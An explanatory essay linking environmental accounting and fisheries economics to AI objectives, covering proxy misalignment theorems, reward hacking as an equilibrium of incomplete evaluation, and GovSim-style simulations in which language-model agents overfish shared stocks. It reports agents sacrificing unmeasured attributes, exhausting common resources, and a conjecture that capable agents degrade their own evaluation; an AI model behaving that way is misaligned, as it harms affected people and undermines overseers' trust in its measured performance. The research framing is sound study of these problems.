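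The formula also assumes that σ stays the same however little of a stock is left. Neumayer explains that an ecosystem may absorb piecemeal damage for a long time, then break down quickly once it passes a threshold that is often unknown. An estimate of σ from the years before the breakdown could be accurate for those years but useless afterwards.

### How far evidence can decide

In *Introduction and overview*, the first chapter of *Weak versus Strong Sustainability*, Neumayer (2025) argues that nobody can conclusively falsify either view, because both depend on what people will invent and need in the distant future. He still finds weak sustainability more plausible for the supply of natural resources, and strong sustainability more plausible for environmental amenities and nature's capacity to absorb pollution. Hanley et al. go further and call the choice between the two largely a matter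 of belief.

That seems too pessimistic about narrower questions. Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte studied 26 countries from 1995 to 2009 and found that clean and dirty energy were fairly good substitutes. Cohen and colleagues consider the methods robust. The finding helps a government decide whether it can do without coal, but it can't show that produced capital will always replace nature.

### A price that rises without limit

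Hanley et al. also argue that genuine savings don't formally require weak sustainability, only a willingness to value nature in money. The worked example partly supports this, because an accountant who kept updating the price of B would have recorded the loss. In 2003, Giles Atkinson and colleagues proposed including critical stocks in the accounts in this way. As a stock falls towards its critical level, its shadow price should approach infinity.

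Suppose a fish stock of 100 has a critical level of 40, and the shadow price is 60 / (stock − 40). The price is 1 at the start, 2 when the stock is 70, 10 when it is 46 and 60 when it is 41. The total charge for depletion also grows without limit as the stock nears 40, so no finite gain elsewhere can justify reaching that level.

The total charge for running down a stock matters more than the final price. At σ = 2 in the earlier example, the price of B also rises without limit as B runs out, yet raising A from 1 to 4 makes up for losing all of B. The price has to climb fast enough that no gain can cover the charge for losing the whole stock. Even then, a project can run the stock down almost to collapse. Running the fish down from 100 to 41 costs about 246 in total, so a project that earned 300 would pass the test while leaving the stock one unit above collapse.

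Dietz and Neumayer object that nobody can measure such a price. Economists would have to estimate what people would pay to avoid the loss, which is hard for small losses and beyond present methods for the loss of a critical stock. They conclude that anyone concerned with strong sustainability will find genuine savings largely uninteresting. The proposal also requires knowing the critical level, and someone who knows it could simply forbid going below it, though a rising price would also charge more for depletion as the stock approaches that level.

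The risk of collapse can also lower the value of a stock. Agarwala, Coyle and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring for the future, not the past*, model a forest that will collapse at some unknown date within the next *T* years, with every date equally likely. If the forest yields constant benefits until then and the discount rate is *r*, its value as a share of what a permanent forest would be worth is

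1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

With a discount rate of 4% and a limit of 30 years, the share is about 42%. An accountant who used this figure would charge less for felling the forest because it probably won't last anyway. That makes sense if the danger is a wildfire that felling doesn't affect. If felling causes the collapse, the trees that hold it off should have a higher price, as Atkinson and colleagues proposed.

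### Safe minimum standards

The alternative is to set a limit on the stock itself. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed safe minimum standards in 1952, originally for protecting species. Under such a standard, people keep a species at or above a minimum viable level unless the cost is unacceptably high. They don't need to know what the species is worth in money, but they do need to know roughly how large a population it needs to survive. If that threshold is uncertain, the limit has to include a margin. Neumayer recommends keeping greenhouse gas emissions well below the level that scientists consider critical on the best available evidence.

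*Strong sustainability in the SEEA and the wider indicator landscape* (2025) describes the same approach for environmental accounts, which is to identify the critical natural capital and then the level at which to preserve it. Ekins and Simon found substantial gaps between such standards and actual conditions in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Dietz and Neumayer warn against reducing these gaps to a single sum of money, because a large sum could mean either that a country is far from its standards or that it is close but the remaining steps are expensive. Neumayer's *Conclusions* (2025) recommends a separate measure for each critical form of natural capital instead of one overall index.

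The standard's weak point is its exception for cost. Nobody has defined "unacceptably high", and Neumayer suspects that this explains much of the idea's popularity, since everyone can supply their own figure. Some supporters say that the standard avoids having to estimate the benefits of saving each species. Neumayer replies that someone still has to make the difficult choice of which species to save, because there isn't enough money to save them all.

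Wilfred Beckerman argued that the money needed to save every one of the several million beetle species could instead provide clean water in poor countries. Michael Jacobs answered that governments rarely face a choice between an obscure species and basic health care. Neumayer adds that people who don't care about each beetle species may still want to save the rainforests where most beetles live. Robert Costanza's stricter rule allows no further decline in total natural capital until there is solid evidence that it would be safe. This avoids the choice between species but doesn't account for the cost of protection. In Neumayer's view, economists can look for the cheapest way to meet a standard, but voters have to decide how much risk to accept and how much to pay.

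## A formal model of what happens to attributes the objective leaves out

National accountants try to price the stocks that a country runs down, but an agent maximising a proxy gives no weight to stocks the proxy omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a mathematical model of what happens to the omitted stocks under such an agent.

### The model and its first theorem

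In the model, a designer cares about L attributes of the world. Each is a number, and higher values are better. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, so some combinations of values are impossible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The designer's true utility depends on all L attributes, but the designer can't write them all down. The agent therefore gets a proxy that includes only some of them. The agent changes the world gradually, always within the available resources, until the proxy is as high as possible.

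By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its minimum. To prove this, suppose the agent has stopped while an unnamed attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that the agent could spend on a named one. This would raise the proxy, so the agent can't have maximized it yet.

This alone doesn't prove that the agent does harm. If the unnamed attributes matter little, the gains in the named ones may outweigh the losses.

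### A recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Because the values are squared, each further point uses more resources than the last. Going from 3 to 4 uses 7 units, and going from 6 to 7 uses 13.

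Wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose these two start at 3 each, diversity and wellbeing start at 6 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. The starting numbers are illustrative. The table shows one possible path, in which the agent treats the two attributes in each pair alike.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy | True utility |
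|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best possible state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back at its starting level | 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility peaks when the proxy has made about half of its total gain, and it falls below its starting level only in the last tenth of that gain. Designers who watch only the proxy see steady improvement throughout.

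Choosing different attributes doesn't help. A proxy that includes any two of the four leads to a final utility of 14.1, and even one that includes three leads to 17.3, still below 18.

In this example the attributes are perfect substitutes, since a point of revenue always makes up for a point of wellbeing. Between the last two rows, the agent gives up 4.6 points of diversity and wellbeing to gain 0.8 points of revenue and engagement. Even a firm believer in weak sustainability would therefore count the final state as a loss.

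The rise before the fall suggests limiting how hard an agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which a fixed objective about outcomes tends to produce catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces valuable results. The paper also notes that most known reward hacking is benign, and that it is unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid.

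### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must either become impossible or push utility below any given level. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must have a minimum low enough that things get very bad before the attribute reaches it. The result then holds regardless of which attributes the proxy includes and what method the agent uses.

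A smaller example from Neth shows this, which the recommendation example can't do because its attributes stop at zero. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True utility is their sum, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The proxy includes only happiness. If both attributes start at 3 and neither can fall below zero, maximizing the proxy lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would push it to that limit to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and true utility would end at about −5.7.

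Neth argues that the first condition is both too weak and too strong as an account of when proxies do harm. It is too weak because it can hold even when maximising the proxy helps. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2, with a minimum of zero, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25 because beauty can't fall far enough to do much damage. The condition is too strong because it rules out every utility function that has a worst possible value, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

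Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute omitted from the proxy starts above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the initial state. By Theorem 1, an agent that fully maximises the proxy will then reduce utility below its initial level. The recommendation system meets this condition because the best achievable utility with wellbeing at zero is 17.3, less than the initial 18. A system that started with all four attributes at 2 would not meet it, and maximising the proxy would increase utility. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best achievable states keep some omitted attribute above its minimum. It guarantees that the agent misses the best outcome, but the agent may still improve on the initial state.

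Actual Balance resembles the idea of a critical stock, though Neth doesn't make the comparison. In both cases, no achievable gain elsewhere can make up for the loss. Unlike the idea of a critical stock, Actual Balance depends on how good things are now, so an attribute can meet the condition in a prosperous company but not in a failing one.

Neth concludes that decision theory leads to a dilemma. People are supposed to maximise a utility function, but the true one is usually too complicated to write down, and maximising any fixed proxy eventually does harm. Neth's examples include policies that pursue only GDP growth. The argument concerns the long run, however, and Neth concedes that it can't be used to predict how soon the harm will come.

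### Sensitivity, and its likeness to a shadow price

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much each attribute matters at a given moment by its sensitivity:

sensitivity = extra utility from a little more of the attribute / extra resources this uses

In the recommendation example, each attribute's sensitivity is 1 / (2 × its level). At the start it is 0.167 for revenue and engagement and 0.083 for diversity and wellbeing, so moving resources towards the proxy's attributes, revenue and engagement, raises utility. At the best state all four sensitivities are 0.1. By the fourth row of the table they are 0.075 for revenue and engagement and 0.215 for diversity and wellbeing, so each further shift towards the proxy's attributes lowers utility.

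Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't mention shadow prices, but their idea of sensitivity is closely related. The numerator of sensitivity is the attribute's shadow price, and the denominator is the amount of resources needed to supply more of it. In the example, the shadow price of wellbeing stays at 1. Its sensitivity rises because supplying more wellbeing takes fewer resources as it becomes scarce, so neglecting it wastes more and more of the available resources.

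### Two remedies and what they assume

The first remedy is to make the agent keep every unnamed attribute at its current level. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the example, the agent uses up the spare resources and stops at 19.5, just below the maximum of 20. This remedy is difficult to apply because the agent has to leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate it by penalising an agent for any change it makes to the world, but that approach has its own problems.

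The second remedy is to update the proxy often. This fails if the agent can be wasteful, because it might wreck an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain before anyone can react. In that worst case, the designer does best to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers unnamed attributes only as much as it must to raise named ones. The designer names the attributes with the highest sensitivities, lets the agent make a small change, and then chooses again. In the example, the designers can keep revenue and engagement in the proxy until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop.

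This also requires the agent to move slowly compared with the designer's checks and to let the designer change its objective. Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy always includes the most and least sensitive attributes while the agent holds the rest fixed, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

Neth objects that the attributes worth naming change over time, so the designer must be able to measure every one of them and its effect on true utility. A designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping whenever things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a general sense of whether things are improving, but even that can mislead, because the harm may come late or something unrelated to the agent may have caused the decline.

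### Naming every attribute is not enough

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy can include everything that matters and still go wrong if it trades attributes against each other at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant agent's proxy includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, and the agent has accurate data on both. Some proxies that rise with both attributes are still highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

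The recommendation example shows roughly how accurate the weights need to be. If the proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement twice their proper weight, true utility ends at about 19.0, better than the initial 18. With three times the proper weight, it ends at 17.9. Rough weights can therefore be good enough, as they were for the weight on trust in the support example. Cross and colleagues prove that disastrous proxies exist but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

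### What economists found about pay

Economists had studied a similar problem in how people are paid. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the controversy over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics preferred to pay teachers a fixed salary because they feared that teachers would otherwise neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

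In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The worker will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided, so an employer who pays a fixed wage can ask for a sensible mix. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, the worker puts all their attention into that task. So when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero.

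Holmstrom and Milgrom also apply the model to a stock, customers' goodwill, which is hard to value. A salesperson builds up or neglects this goodwill while making sales. If the firm owns the goodwill and needs both kinds of work, it should pay a fixed wage. If the salesperson owns it, a strong incentive to sell can be best, because they also bear any loss of goodwill. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no bonus for sales or profit. This fits the theory, though it can't rule out other explanations.

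Less extreme cases call for a smaller bonus instead of none. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for the measured task is

value of one more unit of measured work − (value of a unit of unmeasured work × units of it displaced)

This has the same form as the calculation for the hasty support agent, where the best bonus would fall to zero at the break-even rate of 2 tickets per point of trust. If measured work instead increases unmeasured work, the displacement is negative and the bonus should be larger than the measured work alone would justify.

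*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in the same tradition. The paper calls two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. "Substitutes" here refers to the worker's effort, so two tasks can be substitutes because they compete for the worker's time, even if the results of one can never replace the results of the other.

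### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, which doesn't cover every circumstance. People write such contracts because they can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Designers of rewards face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard omissions as routine and largely unavoidable.

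Human contracts work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box moved across a room and doesn't mention the vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded on the same terms knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need agents that can work out such implied terms from the norms of the people around them.

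They also draw two lessons from the research on pay. One is to weaken the reward for what is easy to measure, such as a self-driving car's speed, so that a less reliable reward for cooperative driving still has some effect. The fixed wage doesn't carry over to training, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from. The other lesson is to reward an agent for wider results, like making the salesperson an owner. A system that tags photographs for a social network could also earn reward for the network's size and lose it for bad publicity. The reward would then reflect some stocks that the company cares about, but not losses that fall entirely on outsiders.

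### From pay to AI evaluation

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The evaluation drives a share λ of the agent's behaviour, and the rest comes from absorbed goals that match the designer's. The distortion index for each aspect is the weight the agent gives it divided by the weight it deserves. This index is 1 − λ for every unmeasured aspect, which is lower than for any measured one. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured aspect and usually puts in less.

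The recommendation example is a special case of this model if the effort spent on each attribute is the square of its level. Suppose the evaluation gives revenue and engagement their proper weights and ignores the other two attributes. True utility ends at about 19.0 when λ is 0.5, at 16.6 when λ is 0.8, and at 14.1, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, when λ is 1. Partly absorbed goals can therefore prevent much of the harm without better measurement.

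Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Each tool adds an aspect of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 aspects and 100 tools give 5,050. Evaluators who check five aspects per tool would cover 91% of them in the first case and 10% in the second. The argument assumes that the share of pairs that interact stays fixed as tools are added, and it counts aspects but does not weight them by importance. Wang and Huang propose testing the prediction by giving the same model more tools, but report no such experiment. They also conjecture, without establishing it, that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

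### Where these models stop applying

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, attributes behave more like shares of a budget than like stocks. If community wellbeing falls to zero, an agent with a new objective can restore it in full by giving back the resources, whereas customers' trust may return slowly or never. Nothing in the model grows back by itself, as fish populations do, so the model can't distinguish a sustainable rate of use from an excessive one. Actions also affect utility immediately in the model, which makes the second remedy look safer than it is. When effects are delayed, a designer who checks often may still find the damage too late.

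The harm also depends on attributes competing for resources. The proof of Theorem 1 requires every cut in an unnamed attribute to free something that the agent can spend on a named one. If lower wellbeing drives away the users who bring in revenue, a cut can lose more revenue than the freed resources generate, so the agent has a reason to protect wellbeing. Wang and Huang concede a similar point about aspects of quality that improve together, such as accuracy and coherence, which both benefit from more careful reasoning. But the agent will protect wellbeing only up to the level that brings in the most revenue, which may be well below what the community needs.

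## Simulated fisheries: agents harvesting a stock that grows back

Fish breed and forests regrow, so people can harvest them indefinitely if they don't take too much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out this regrowth, but models from fisheries economics include it, and researchers have used those models to test AI agents.

An agent may catch every fish in a lake because it misjudges how fast they breed (a failure of calculation), because other agents will take whatever it leaves (a failure of cooperation), or because its objective rewards emptying the lake (a failure of objective). Calculating more accurately helps only with the first, so researchers need to identify which failure they have observed.

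### How fast a stock regrows

The usual model is logistic growth:

growth per step = *r*S(1 − S/K)

S is the stock, K is the capacity (the largest stock the lake can support) and *r* is the growth rate when fish are few. (In earlier formulas *r* was the discount rate, which is δ here.) Total growth is low when there are few fish to breed or little room for more, and it peaks in between, when the stock is K/2. The stock then grows by *r*K/4 per step, which is the largest sustainable catch. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) applies the same curve to a shared energy reserve.

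With a capacity of 100 tons and a growth rate of 0.1, the largest sustainable catch is 2.5 tons per step, at a stock of 50 tons. A catch of 3 tons per step eventually empties the lake. A catch of 1.6 tons matches growth at a stock of either 80 or 20 tons, so someone who sees only the catch can't tell a healthy lake from a badly depleted one.

### Why a sole owner may empty the lake

Giving a shared lake to one owner removes the externality between the people who fish it. But Colin Clark showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) that a sole owner who sees the whole stock may still choose to exhaust it.

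The owner compares two investments. One more ton left in the lake adds *r*(1 − 2S/K) tons to each step's growth. A ton caught now instead earns the discount rate δ, the return that the owner demands for waiting. The owner does best to fish until the two are equal. If fishing costs nothing and the price is constant, the best stock to leave after each catch is

(K/2)(1 − δ/*r*)

If δ is greater than *r*, the result is negative, and the owner does best to catch everything at once. Clark concluded that this could apply even to blue whales, because they reproduce slowly compared with the return on other investments.

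An AI agent's discount rate is δ = 1/(discount factor) − 1, so a discount factor of 0.99 gives a δ of about 0.0101. The table shows how large a fish stock agents with different discount factors would keep, as a share of the lake's capacity.

| Growth rate *r* | Discount factor 0.9 (horizon of 10 steps) | Discount factor 0.99 (100 steps) | Discount factor 0.999 (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nothing | about 45% | about 49% |
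| 0.02 | nothing | about 25% | about 47% |
| 0.01 | nothing | nothing | about 45% |

The agent with a discount factor of 0.99 depletes the slower-growing stocks because leaving fish to breed would not increase its total discounted catch. If the lake starts full, with 100 tons of fish, emptying it immediately gives a total of 100 tons. At a growth rate of 0.02, taking 50 tons now and the largest sustainable catch ever after gives a discounted total of 99.5 tons, while the best plan, which leaves about 25 tons in the lake, gives 112. At a growth rate of 0.01, no plan gives more than 100, so the agent empties the lake.

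A longer horizon therefore protects only stocks that recover fast enough. An agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps will exhaust any stock that grows by less than about 1% per step, and an agent with any discount factor below 1 will exhaust a stock that never regrows. This assumes that fish have value only when caught. By contrast, the customers' trust in the ticket example brought in business for as long as it lasted, so a horizon of about 68 days was enough to protect it even though lost trust never returned.

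Changing any of Clark's assumptions can change the answer:

- **Price.** Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, derive a version of the rule in which the price can change. If the price rises by 1% per step, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 keeps almost half of capacity even at a growth rate of 0.01.
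- **Cost.** Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, argued that a similar extinction result depended on special assumptions about how people harvest, and that under a more established assumption even a very slow-growing species should survive. If the last fish are hard to find, for instance, catching them may cost more than they sell for. Trust may lack this protection, since a curt answer takes no more effort when few customers still trust the company.
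- **The starting stock.** Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when the benefit of a catch isn't proportional to its size, an impatient owner may exhaust a small stock but keep a large one. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, added that if a species needs some minimum number to survive, exhausting a small enough stock is optimal at any discount rate. For a stock that is already close to collapse, then, even a very patient owner is no safeguard.

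An owner who follows Clark's rule calculates correctly and has nobody to cooperate with, so if other people wanted the fish to survive, the fault is in the owner's objective.

### GovSim: language models share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish the same lake for 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity, but if less than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.

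Each agent's reward is its own catch. The group can sustainably take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, which adds up to 120 tons per agent over the year. If everyone takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches anything more.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all now old, in the fishery and in two mathematically equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. Most exhausted the resource within two months on average. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 53.3% of runs.

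Clark's rule makes impatience an unlikely explanation. A ton of fish left in the half-full lake becomes two tons a month later, so a sole owner would leave 50 tons in the lake with any discount factor above 0.5. The remaining explanations are poor calculation and poor cooperation, and there is evidence for both. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch alone, outside the simulation, even the best chose a sustainable one no more than about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the resource longer. When the researchers stopped the agents from talking, overuse rose by 22%, which suggests that discussion made up for some of the weakness in individual judgement.

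Piatti and colleagues also tried adding a hint to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. With the hint, the resource lasted four months longer on average. They present the hint as a form of moral reasoning, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gives the agents the sustainable limit, so they may have done better because they no longer had to calculate it.

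*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment. Groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo or DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year in every run. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but with the hint it took exactly the sustainable catch for all 12 months. It also lasted 12 months without the hint in a version with the same mathematics, where housemates had to clear away rubbish instead of catching fish, so weak arithmetic alone doesn't explain its failure in the fishery.

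In mixed groups, the outcome depended on the balance of careful and careless agents. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents could withstand one GPT-4o-mini agent's overfishing in the first month and then persuade it to take less. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake lasted the year in only one of three runs. The GPT-4o-mini agents again cut their catches after the discussion, but by then there were often too few fish left.

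### Newer models can do the sums and still overfish

Agents no longer have much trouble working out the sustainable catch. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents in the GovSim lake each work out their fair share and take 10 tons, without anyone proposing it.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested whether such restraint survives when one agent has more power. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for 12 rounds, and whatever they left each round doubled, up to $120. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run when all four agents were equals, each with a limit of $30 per round, and also when one agent, the "boss", chose last but had the same limit. When the last agent was a "king" who could take everything left, the pool collapsed in every run, after 3.8 rounds on average.

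Poor calculation doesn't explain these collapses well. GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount on separate tests, yet its pool collapsed almost at once when there was a king. The king's choices didn't serve its own interests either. In GPT-5's games with a king, the four agents together earned an average of 185 points. They earned 925 as equals, or about 231 each, so the average king would have done better as an equal even if it had received every point in its own game.

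The pool wasn't a hidden stock in this experiment either, because each agent's payoff included a quarter of the money left at the end of the round. But a dollar left in the pool was worth a quarter of a point to each agent, while a dollar taken was worth a third of a point to the agent who took it, so taking more still brought a small immediate gain.

The energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues comes closest to separating impatience from rivalry. Four copies of a model run households that draw on a shared reserve for 24 rounds. The instructions tell each agent to keep its own electricity supply going and warn that heavy use can reduce what the group has later. The agents can't communicate, but they can switch off some appliances or contribute spare solar power.

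The households need 11 kWh per round from the reserve. When the reserve could regrow by at least that much, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it at or very near a sustainable level. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh per round, they emptied or nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. At least 93% of the shortfall in supply came in the second half of the run, so a test that stopped after 12 rounds would have missed most of the harm.

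For comparison, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested households would do. With a discount factor of 0.95, these households preserved the reserve, but with 0.90 they drained it about as badly as the models did. A single planner acting for all four households preserved it even at 0.90. In these calculations, the reserve collapsed only when households were both self-interested and impatient.

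Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could all produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the models were discounting later rewards. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but didn't help the other two models, so the cause may differ between models.

Sometimes a stock can't be saved without hurting the agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) includes a fishery whose capacity shrinks until it can supply only 28 units per round to five agents who need 35. A collapse there isn't evidence that the agents calculated poorly or acted selfishly, so anyone who blames them should first check that a sustainable plan existed.

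### When more is not better

In a fishery, a bigger catch is always better, apart from its effect on later catches. Other quantities, such as body temperature, need to stay near a target, which biologists call homeostasis, and too much is as harmful as too little. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests language models on simple, long-running tasks that require keeping one or more such quantities in balance. It examines whether these models, which many people assume to be safer than agents trained by reinforcement learning, would also push one quantity up without limit at the expense of everything else.

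Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report, with some surprise, that this clearly happens. The model has no rivals in these tasks, so the cause can't be a failure of cooperation, and its instructions don't reward excess, so a faulty stated objective is unlikely to be the cause. The model has failed to pursue the goal it was given, either because it lost track of the state of the task or because it slipped into maximising. Instructing an agent to keep a balance may therefore not be enough to make it do so.

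### A learned price for fish

In Danassis and colleagues' experiment, eight reinforcement learning agents catch four kinds of fish and sell them to buyers. Each harvester is rewarded for its own revenue and sees only the last prices, its own effort and its own revenue, so the fish stock is hidden from it. A ninth agent sets the prices. It sees the stock, and its reward combines the harvesters' income, the buyers' welfare, fairness and a penalty when any stock falls below its natural level.

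Danassis and colleagues compared the learned prices with ordinary market prices, which match supply and demand. When fish were scarce, the results were as follows:

| Who or what sets the prices | Episodes ending in permanent depletion | Average shortfall below the natural stock |
|---|---|---|
| The market | 9.79% | 97.3% |
| Price-setter with all four goals | 4.59% | 82.1% |
| Price-setter rewarded only for the stock | 2.24% | 63.3% |

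The price-setter more than halved the risk of depletion, but even in its best result, the lake's fish stock remained well below its natural level. In a setting with more plentiful fish, pursuing all four goals reduced the welfare of harvesters and buyers by about 7% each.

The harvesters had a discount factor of 0.99, and their fish bred quickly. Under Clark's rule, a sole owner facing a constant price would keep a healthy stock in those conditions, so impatience probably wasn't the main cause of the overfishing. The harvesters competed with one another and couldn't see the stock, and the experiment can't separate these two causes. It does show that an agent that sees the stock and is rewarded for protecting it can reduce depletion by others that are still rewarded only for revenue.

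The learned prices for the four kinds of fish differed from market prices by 170% to 437% on average. Danassis and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from the market price, which cut the difference to between 17% and 20%, and they suggest that such small adjustments are a more realistic route to adoption. But in their results for the setting with more plentiful fish, the average shortfall in the stock rose from 28.7% without the penalty to 33.6% with it. The shortfall under market prices was 34%, so the penalty removed nearly all of the benefit to the fish.

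## Google search ads: measuring the attention that advertising uses up

Danassis and colleagues knew how many fish were in the lake because they had programmed it. Companies that sell advertising depend on people's willingness to look at and click on ads, a stock that is harder to count. Google's engineers found a way to measure how search ads changed this stock, and the company then showed fewer ads on phones.

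### Why short tests favour more ads

Google earns money when someone clicks an ad on the search results page, and an automated auction chooses which ads to show. To judge a change to this system, engineers run an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version while another group keeps the old one. Most of these tests are short, and in the short run more ads usually bring in more money. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) varied the number of ad slots between one and six for over five million users of an Android app store. Extra slots raised revenue by up to 43%, but cut conversions from searches by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%.

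Revenue from search ads has four parts:

revenue = searches × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

Suppose Google shows 10% more ads per search. The extra ads are less appealing, so clicks per ad fall by 6% straight away. Revenue still rises by 3.4%, and the test looks like a success. Over the next few months, users get used to seeing poor ads and become 5% less likely to click any ad. Revenue is then 1.8% below where it started, but the test ended too early to measure the drop.

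Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this learned reluctance "ads blindness". The opposite, which good ads produce, is "ads sightedness". In a blog post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), Greg Linden explains that filling more slots lowers the average quality of the ads, because the company has to use worse ones from its supply.

Linden had worked on the problem earlier at Microsoft. In *The Pollution Effect*, Linden, Meek and Chickering (2011) borrowed from environmental economics and treated irrelevant ads as pollution, because an advertiser who puts people off ads harms every other advertiser. They studied auctions that rank ads by bid × (click rate)^α. When α is 0, only the bid matters, and a higher α favours ads that people click. Earlier simulations based on Yahoo data had found that an α of 0 earned the most, but they assumed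 that the ranking had no effect on how often people looked at ads. When Linden and colleagues added a modest pollution effect, the best α was at least 1. The higher α works like a pollution tax, since it makes irrelevant ads more expensive to show. However, they had assumed the size of the pollution effect and had not measured it.

### Separating what users learn from what they see

Hohnhold and colleagues found that they could not measure the learned effect by running an A/B test for months and watching the gap between the groups change. The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate effect of showing different ads, which also drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system. They tried to correct for the drift with statistical models and found it basically impossible.

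They solved this by adding a "post-period". First, both groups get the same version, to check that they behave alike. Then one group gets version B, usually for about three months. In the post-period, both groups get the same version again, so any remaining difference must come from what users learned earlier. If the control group clicks 100 times per 10,000 ads and the group that had seen more ads clicks 97 times, people have learned from the extra ads to click 3% less.

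This method gives a result only after the treatment has ended. To follow the learning as it happens, Hohnhold and colleagues added a second group that also gets version B. They choose its members afresh every day from a large pool of users who otherwise see version A. On day 60, the fixed group has had 60 days of version B, while almost everyone in the daily group has seen it on few or no earlier days. Both groups see the same version that day, so the difference in their behavior is again due to what the fixed group has learned.

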